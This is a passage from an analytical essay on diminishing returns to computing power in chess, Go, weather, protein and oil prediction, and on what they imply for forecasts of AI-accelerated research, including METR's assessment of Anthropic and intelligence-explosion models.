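Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted both formulas. For three-day weather forecasts, R-squared is 0.94 with the logarithmic formula and 0.92 with the power law. For Go, it is 0.49 and 0.63. These numbers seem to favor logarithmic returns slightly in weather prediction and a power law clearly in Go, but they aren't strictly comparable. To fit the power law, the researchers regressed the logarithm of performance on the logarithm of computing power:

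log P = log k + g log C

The R-squared for this regression measures errors in log P relative to the variation in log P, while the other R-squared measures errors in P relative to the variation in P. *Transformations and R^2* (Scott and Wild, 1991) gives a real example of two practically identical models with very different R-squared values after such transformations.

For example, suppose four programs have ratings of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, and a formula predicts three of them exactly but puts the fourth 250 points too low.

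| Program with the wrong prediction | R-squared from ratings | R-squared from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest, at 250 instead of 500 | 0.975 | 0.70 |
| The strongest, at 2,250 instead of 2,500 | 0.975 | 0.993 |

On the logarithmic scale, the same error counts far more for a weak program than for a strong one. This may help explain why the power law has a higher R-squared for Go, where the logarithmic line badly underestimates AlphaGo and its successors. But the power law may also fit those programs better, because it curves upward on a chart with a horizontal axis marked in tenfold steps. We can't tell from the two R-squared values which explanation is right.

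*Linear regression models*, a set of notes from Duke University, recommends converting both models' predictions into the original units before calculating the errors. A problem would remain for Go, because the power law's fit, unlike the logarithmic formula's, depends on the arbitrary zero of the Elo scale.

Degrees of error have a true zero, but the US temperature record still isn't enough to choose between the logarithmic formula and the power law. If both curves start at the 1972 error of 5.8°F and end at the 2017 error of 3.0°F, then halfway between, counting computing power in tenfold steps, the logarithmic formula gives 4.4°F and the power law about 4.2°F. That gap of 0.23°F is the largest between the curves, and it is only slightly more than the typical scatter of 0.19°F. The record does support steeply diminishing returns to each additional operation.

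### How the scale changes the returns

The choice of scale can also make returns look constant, diminishing or increasing. Suppose a chess program gains 242 Elo points with each tenfold step and plays an opponent that started out equally strong and never improves:

| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
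| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold step in computing power adds the same amount to the rating and four times as much to the odds as the step before, while the gain in expected score shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 4. For each additional operation, returns diminish on all three scales, because ten times the computing power brings only four times the odds. In Jones's Hex experiments, however, returns to training compute increased when measured in odds, because a tenfold step added about 500 rating points, which multiplies the odds by 18.

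Forecast errors have the same problem. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in computing power each reduce a typical temperature error by 1°F, from 6°F to 3°F in total, and predicting the average for the date gives an error of 8°F. One common kind of skill score is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the squared error of that simple prediction. Another reasonable measure is precision, defined here as one divided by the error.

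| Tenfold steps | Error | Skill score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6°F | 44% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5°F | 61% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4°F | 75% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3°F | 86% | 0.33 |

For the same forecasts, the gain from each step is constant when measured in degrees, shrinks when measured as skill and grows when measured as precision. In oil exploration, raising the success rate from 20 to 50 percent cuts the number of dry holes per discovery from four to one, while raising it from 50 to 80 percent cuts the number only from one to 0.25.

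The best scale for measuring performance depends on what people use the result for. An oil company can value success in dollars, but a chess rating has no such link to a practical benefit. Anyone who claims that science has logarithmic returns to computing power therefore needs to state how they measure performance and argue that equal intervals on that measure are equally valuable.

Some comparisons don't depend on the scale used to measure performance. If an old program needs 32 times as much computation to play as well as a new one, the factor is 32 whether the researcher measures playing strength in Elo points, odds or expected score. Developers can also compare the computation needed to reach the same forecast error or the same accuracy in predicting a protein structure.

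### Why methods and machines improve together

Better methods often depend on faster machines. Programmers choose methods that suit the computers they have, and nobody would have trained AlphaGo's networks on a computer from 1990. Researchers also need computation to test new ideas.

A regression with computing power as its only input credits it with much of the progress in methods. If both kinds of progress are steady and their effects simply add, the fitted slope is

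slope = b + a / g

where b is the gain from a tenfold step with the method held fixed, a is the yearly gain from better methods, and g is the number of tenfold steps a year. In chess, g is 0.14. If a tenfold step were worth only 120 Elo points and better programming added 17 points a year, the regression would find a slope of about 241, nearly the same as the actual 242.

The regression on changes can partly correct this. If better methods add about the same amount between each pair of observations, that amount goes into the constant term, not the slope. The 93 points for chess may therefore be closer than 242 to the effect of hardware alone, but it is a poor estimate because the confidence interval is wide and the records may contain errors.

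Adding a separate measure of progress in methods won't necessarily solve the problem. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The last of these requires both the new program and the new machine. Christiano proposed testing an old and a new program on both old and new hardware, and offered prizes for doing it well.

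Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* included a test of Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s with a rating of 2,415 on a 1994 computer. Hippke gave Rebel about 200 times as much computation per move and played it against Stockfish 13 with the same amount. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind. Stockfish's rating at that setting was 3,630, so Rebel's was 2,689. The additional computation had added 274 points, or about 120 for each tenfold increase in computation.

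In a separate test, Stockfish needed only 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel at 16 million. Cutting Stockfish's computation from the level of the main match to 20,000 positions therefore cost it about 941 points, or 320 per tenfold step. At that rate, Stockfish would have had a rating of about 2,900 with the 90,000 positions per move that Rebel could search on the 1994 computer. This gives a rough version of Christiano's division:

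| Source of the gain from 2,415 to 3,630 | Elo points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware with the old program | 274 | 23% |
| New program on the old hardware | about 480 | 40% |
| Additional gain from having both | about 460 | 38% |

Hippke attributes 23 percent of the progress to hardware, which assigns the whole last row to software. Assigning that row to hardware would raise hardware's share to about 60 percent. Neither choice is right, because the old program couldn't make good use of the new machine and the new program couldn't reach its full strength on the old one. The estimate for Stockfish on old hardware is uncertain, since programs usually lose more points per step when they have little computation. Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the older developers could have afforded, which probably includes Stockfish 13's neural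 network.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with programs for SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware, so software and hardware improvements contributed about equally over those two decades. If the two gains add, a regression on hardware alone would find about twice hardware's true effect.

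Older surveys reached similar proportions with weaker evidence. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace found in 2013 that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware in several areas of computing, which would put hardware's share of the total between half and two-thirds. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* puts the share at about half for chess and Go but calls the chess estimates very noisy. For both games, Grace took a published estimate of the gain from doubling the hardware and credited software with the remaining progress. This method doesn't separate the gains that need both better hardware and better software, and any error in the hardware estimate changes the software result.

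### How large the error could be

Experiments that hold the method fixed give an idea of how far the regressions could be wrong:

| Experiment | Gain per tenfold step, method fixed | Gain per tenfold step, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Rebel 6 | 120 Elo points | 242 Elo points |
| Chess, Stockfish 8 | 174 Elo points | 242 Elo points |
| Chess, Stockfish 13 | 320 Elo points | 242 Elo points |
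| Proteins, Rosetta | 0.3 to 0.8 GDT_TS points | 6.7 GDT_TS points |

The chess regression's estimate falls between the result for an old program, Rebel, on faster machines and the result for a newer one, Stockfish 13, on slower machines. It is twice the gain for Rebel, and it understates how much Stockfish 13 depends on modern hardware. Strong programs that already draw most of their games gain less from faster hardware, as little as 71 points per step for Stockfish 14. The gap is much larger in protein structure prediction because AlphaFold 2 replaced the way programs used computation, while chess programs kept searching a tree of moves.

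Go, weather prediction and oil exploration have no equivalent test. The Hex experiments used a method similar to AlphaGo's, but on a simpler game. In weather prediction, Källén and Magnusson found that new observations contributed less than better models, which suggests that observations alone don't explain the trend. But they studied the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics, while the regression covers temperatures near the ground.

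Bohi estimated that 3D surveys raised the success rate of oil exploration by about 30 percentage points in total, which provides a rough check on the BP regression. That regression attributes nearly 230 points to the growth in the company's computing power from 1999 to 2020. A gain that large isn't credible, even if depletion hid much of the benefit.

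## How fast accuracy would improve if computing power keeps growing

The yearly improvement in accuracy equals the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power multiplied by the number of such increases per year. The computing power used for US weather prediction grew by about 51 percent a year, which is a tenfold increase every 5.6 years, or 1.8 per decade. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, which is a tenfold increase every 1.4 years, or 7.0 per decade.

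The table applies both rates to the slopes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Some of these slopes are probably much too steep, especially the one for proteins.

| Domain | Gain per tenfold step | Gain in ten years at 51% a year | Gain in ten years at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 430 | 1,690 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 440 | 1,720 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 0.6°F | 2.3°F |
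| Protein structure | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 12 | 47 |
| Offshore oil, before depletion | 43 percentage points | 77 | 300 |

### Where the projections fail

If the three-day temperature error fell in a straight line, by 0.33°F per step, it would drop from 3.0°F in 2017 to zero in 51 years at the slower rate of computing growth and in 13 years at the faster one. Chaos in the atmosphere makes zero error impossible, and the power law never reaches it. After ten years at the slower rate, the straight line gives an error of 2.4°F and the power law gives 2.6°F. At the faster rate they give 0.7°F and 1.7°F, so the choice of formula matters much more when computing power grows quickly.

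Extending the other lines also gives unrealistic results. At the faster rate, the protein line would pass the maximum score of 100 in under three years. In chess, the projected gain of 1,690 Elo points would make the future program a favorite over today's by about 17,000 to one. Yet if today's program drew only one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would be only about 510 points ahead.

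The oil regression gives the strangest results, because it also subtracts 14 percentage points a year for depletion. If a company started with a success rate of 31 percent, the recent figure for high-impact wells, its rate would fall to zero after five years with slower growth in computing power, or reach 100 percent after a little over four years with faster growth.

Even below these limits, the faster projections are probably too high. The slopes include gains from better methods, which may not improve five times as fast just because computing power grows five times as fast. Suppose again that chess programs gain 120 Elo points from each tenfold step in computing power and 17 points a year from better programming. At 0.70 steps a year, they would gain 101 points a year, but multiplying the regression's slope by 0.70 gives 169.

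### How falling prices paid for growth

Doubling computing power has a small effect compared with doubling other kinds of capital. Thompson, Ge and Manso found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11 for computing power, so doubling it improves performance by 1 to 8 percent. They cite estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, so doubling physical capital adds 19 to 32 percent. The comparison is rough, because the exponents for computing depend on the scale used to measure performance. But it helps explain why computing power could drive steady progress only while it was becoming much cheaper.

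The three researchers estimated prices from what chess and Go machines actually cost, because no published price index fit their data closely. For chess, computing power per dollar grew about 48 percent a year, in line with Moore's Law. For Go, they report that the cost per gigaflops dropped by 117 percent a year. A price can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they presumably mean that a dollar bought 117 percent more computing power each year. They had too little cost data to estimate a trend for weather computers. If the chess figure applied there too, the 51 percent annual growth in computing power would have raised spending by only about 2 percent a year.

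A machine with ten times the computing power of the last one costs

10 / (1 + r)ⁿ

times as much, where r is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar and n is the number of years between the two machines.

| Yearly improvement in computing power per dollar | Cost relative to the last machine, at 51% growth | Cost relative to the last machine, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.1 times | 5.7 times |
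| 20% | 3.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 5% | 7.6 times | 9.3 times |
| None | 10 times | 10 times |

If chips nearly stop improving, each tenfold increase in computing power will cost nearly ten times as much as the last but improve accuracy by no more than the last one did. Thompson, Ge and Manso expected progress in many fields to slow for this reason.

Prices of AI chips don't show such a slowdown yet. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then sped up sharply as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or again about 49 percent a year over nine years.

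These figures use the peak speeds on chipmakers' specification sheets. Weather or seismic simulations that need more numerical precision than AI does, or that spend most of their time moving data, may have sped up much less.

The market price of renting chips can also rise while the chips improve. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the yearly rental price of Nvidia's H100 had risen 40 percent by spring 2026. By late November, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

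The price of matching an old result falls much faster than the price of hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 1.49, better methods, competition and other changes accounted for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7. They also note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has required more expensive models.

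### How long AI computing can grow fivefold a year

The faster rate depends on rapidly rising spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold growth you get by dividing the fivefold growth in computing power by the improvement in chips. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about $75 billion in four years.

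Bengio and colleagues think it is technically feasible for computing power to keep growing at its current rate until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. They are less sure that investors will keep paying for this growth. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

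Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent after five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

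Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time from starting a project to finishing the product. According to the paper, uncertain investors are likely to expand in stages, checking the returns before committing more money. If each stage were ten times larger than the last and the first took two years, the next two would take three and four years.

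Electricity may limit growth in computing power more than money does. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, up from 485 in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). It expects consumption by AI-focused data centers to triple over the same period (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*).

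Tripling the electricity more than triples computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold and its estimated computing power 17-fold, so computing per watt improved by about a third a year. If that continues, three times the electricity would support about 13 times the computing power in 2030. That growth rate, 67 percent a year, is much closer to the historical rate for weather prediction than to fivefold a year.

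By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If total AI computing grew only 13-fold, a single training run would need nearly 80 times its present share of the total. Developers might achieve part of that increase by training for longer or moving chips from other work, but they couldn't repeat the increase.

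A slowdown in computing could delay AI's abilities by years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. They measured progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. In their model, task length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one rate halves the other. With the slowdown, AI that succeeds at half of all month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at 80 percent of them arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The model assumes that computing power, not research labor, limits the discovery of better methods, so it would not apply if AI could speed up that research without more computing power.

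### Computing power for science

Little of this growth has reached the machines scientists use for large simulations. In a report for the Chinese outlet Guancha, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 翁 (2026) writes that the combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers rose by only 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaflops. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 27 years. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, a rate that would increase it tenfold every 2.1 years.

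Half a year is too short to establish a trend, and a few large machines can change the total considerably. But only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest since it began in 1993, and its organizers say that more and more new hardware is going into AI clusters. If weather centers' computing power grew no faster than the list's total did, the regression implies that the three-day error would fall by 0.12°F in a decade, compared with 0.6°F at the historical rate.

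An agency with a fixed budget could do better than that by buying chips as they improve. At 49 percent a year, its computing power would grow tenfold every 5.8 years, almost the historical pace for weather prediction, if its programs ran well on AI chips. Trained weather models run well on these chips, but they need little of the computing power that AI companies are buying. Training GraphCast took about 1/500,000 of the operations used for Grok 4, and later weather networks stopped improving because they ran short of data. The fivefold rate is therefore a poor guide to progress in weather prediction, whether an agency uses physical simulation or a trained network. It may be more relevant to protein language models, which can train on billions of sequences and still predict structures better as they grow.

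### What accuracy is worth

Thompson, Ge and Manso cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. About 96 percent of the population relies on NOAA's forecasts, directly or through other services. The estimate covers all forecasts, so we can't use it to value an improvement of a third of a degree. But when forecasts are worth this much, a small gain can justify a new computer. If a tenfold increase in computing power costs an extra $100 million a year, it pays for itself by making forecasts about 0.3 percent more valuable.

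If computing power stopped getting cheaper, the next step would cost $1 billion a year and would need to add 3 percent to justify its cost. The step after that would cost $10 billion and would need to add 32 percent. The regression gives the same 0.33°F improvement for each step, so what had been a bargain would be a bad investment by the second step.

An oil company that succeeds with 30 percent of its wells drills 3.33 wells per discovery on average. At 31 percent, it drills 3.23. Thompson, Ge and Manso put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million, so an improvement of one percentage point would save about $70 million per discovery. Even at $100 million a well, it would save about $11 million. A company that already succeeds with 60 percent of its wells would save only a quarter as much from the same improvement.

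The value of a forecast can also jump when its accuracy crosses a threshold. Suppose the forecast low is 36°F and a farmer must decide whether to protect a crop that frost would damage at 32°F. Protection costs 13 percent of what a frost would destroy, so it is worth buying only if the chance of frost is above 13 percent. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and average 3.0°F, the chance is 14 percent and the farmer pays for protection. Another tenfold increase in computing power lowers the average error to 2.67°F and the chance to 12 percent, so the farmer can save the money. A farmer whose protection costs 20 percent of the loss would go without it in both cases.

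Across a whole country, these jumps largely average out because people have different thresholds and face different weather. They don't average out when most users need about the same accuracy, as many biologists do. A predicted protein structure with large errors may help biologists choose an experiment but can't replace one. Once AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as accurate as measurements, laboratories could use some of them in place of measured structures. A gain of ten GDT_TS points is far more useful when it brings a prediction up to that accuracy than when the prediction stays well below it. Further gains add little because the measurements also contain errors.

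Nobody has reliably estimated the monetary value of that jump. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a market of $2.6 billion in 2021, but the figure comes from a report on protein engineering as a whole. It measures companies' sales, which may be very different from what accurate structures are worth to the scientists who use them.

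## What diminishing returns imply for forecasts of AI-driven science

If each tenfold increase in computing power raises accuracy by the same amount, and the same is true for AI systems, then exponential growth in computing power gives science steady progress without acceleration. People who expect acceleration reply that AI can also invent better methods and do researchers' work. The regressions on computing power can't test that claim, because humans did nearly all the research in the years the data cover.

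### The case for steady progress

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses progress in terms of effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with computing per dollar growing by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which multiply to about 11. If AI's abilities grow with the logarithm of effective compute, they improve by the same amount every year. If they grow in proportion to it, they improve about tenfold every year. The paper considers either possible, or anything in between.

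Even a large improvement in one part of research may do little for the whole. Computer designers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It also applies to a research project:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time spent on the stage AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: four to choose a target and design a molecule, and six for laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

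| Speed-up of the design stage | Total time, experiments and trials unchanged | Total time, experiments and trials twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 7 years |
| 2 times | 8 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 6.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.0 years | 3.0 years |

If experiments and trials take as long as before, even instant design makes the project only 1.7 times faster. Speeding up design a thousandfold instead of tenfold saves less than five more months, while halving the time for experiments and trials saves three years.

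Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities will. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) describes their example from medicine, in which AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor et al. ask whether the trials could be redesigned.

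In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, a ten-year project can become ten times faster only if everything that AI can't speed up fits into one year.

But the formula describes how long a project takes, not how likely it is to succeed. If one drug candidate in ten passes its trials, and better predictions raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs, even if none arrives sooner. Oil companies gained similarly from 3D surveys, by drilling fewer dry holes.

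Research also gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort. A growing research workforce kept progress from slowing in those industries, much as growing computing power did in weather prediction.

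### Better methods and more researchers

Diminishing returns limit how much computing power can improve a given method, but AI might find a better method, as human researchers did with trained weather models and AlphaFold 2. If AI systems regularly found methods like these, science could advance quickly even if each method had poor returns to computing power.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument well before today's AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain that he expects each technology to level off, but new ones to replace the old fast enough to keep overall progress exponential. They argue that disagreements about AI's future have more to do with assumptions about the history of technology than with technical facts. The cases of scientific prediction only partly fit Kurzweil's pattern. New methods did replace old ones, but at irregular intervals and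 with gains of very different sizes. In Go, nine years passed between the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's first victory over a professional.

AI can also add research labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

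These AI researchers could then develop better AI, which would do research even faster. Chan and colleagues call the possible result an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less.

### Anthropic's research speed

The best evidence that this process has begun comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

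The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. The acceleration is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose the index rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If training compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, and training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. *AI is dramatically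 accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, then estimates how much extra research labor this would take. She assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labor. She raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

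Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports may be too high, and her result depends heavily on the square root. If labor counted for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, the first estimate would be about three to five times as much labor. Her calculation also implies steeply diminishing returns to labor, since about ten times as much labor only doubles the rate of progress.

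Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

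### Returns to research effort

Whether such an acceleration can sustain itself depends partly on r, the return to research effort. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

Suppose AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If nothing else limits them and they don't duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes

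2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | about 10 days | 1.7 years |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

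Bloom's finding does not rule this out, because new ideas can become harder to find even when r is above 1. Human researchers don't multiply when they make a discovery, so companies and universities had to hire more of them to keep progress steady, whereas AI researchers could multiply without any hiring.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much AI must improve research for progress to accelerate without more human labor or computing, assuming that r is 1. It estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index. Those 15 points would therefore have to increase research effort tenfold, or by roughly 15 percent per point. In an Anthropic survey, engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen by about 16 points. That is only 9 percent per point, and according to the paper, the fourfold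 figure is very likely too high.

The index's logarithmic returns don't prevent acceleration, because if every point raises research effort by the same percentage, steady gains on the index produce exponential growth in that effort, much as steady gains in Elo points multiply the odds of winning. The result also depends on r. If r were 1.9, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent per point, and the same survey would suggest that AI had already reached it.

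An acceleration could also end. The paper considers a case in which training AI requires two processes and AI research improves only one of them. As that process needs fewer resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, and progress stalls, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

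### Can labor replace computing?

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If a company suddenly had 100 times as much research labor but no more computing power for experiments, its progress would depend on how easily labor can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the table, labor and computing start out equally important, and only labor grows.

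| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | Research effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5. Additional AI researchers would then have ideas they couldn't test. Cotra's square root corresponds to a σ of 1.

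Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond by using much more computing per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if r were also high enough.

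They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. A new method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may need to run some experiments at nearly full scale. When they measured computing power by the number of such experiments a company could run, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

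The data are too weak to decide between these estimates. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years they list add up to only 25. Their employee counts include people who don't do research, and they estimated many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

The weakest estimate is for research computing, which they set at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which final training runs used only 10 percent of research and development computing and experiments used the rest. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

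The assumption matters most for the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu calculated research computing from training compute and also used training compute as a control, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the regression. This tends to push the estimate of σ toward zero. They acknowledge that they in effect assumed the number of large experiments never changed.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better extrapolation would reduce the need for large ones. One direct test would be to assign research teams random amounts of labor and computing, but it would be expensive.

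### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast sharply after METR's assessment. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

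They estimate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. A surprise this large is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that their model was missing something important, and they had not settled on an explanation.

Their other methods mostly give dates in 2027 or 2028. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so the methods' agreement is weaker support than it would be if each used separate data.

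The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Around the end of November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and would delay AI self-improvement by two weeks. A short delay at one company would change the forecast's dates only slightly, but longer delays at several companies could make the forecast wrong even if its model of AI research were right.

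### Proving theorems and choosing questions

An AI system that improves AI research may not improve other sciences equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones useful throughout the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, because an AI system can change a program, run it and see the result quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

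Mathematics also offers quick feedback, and AI has advanced very quickly there. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. AI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

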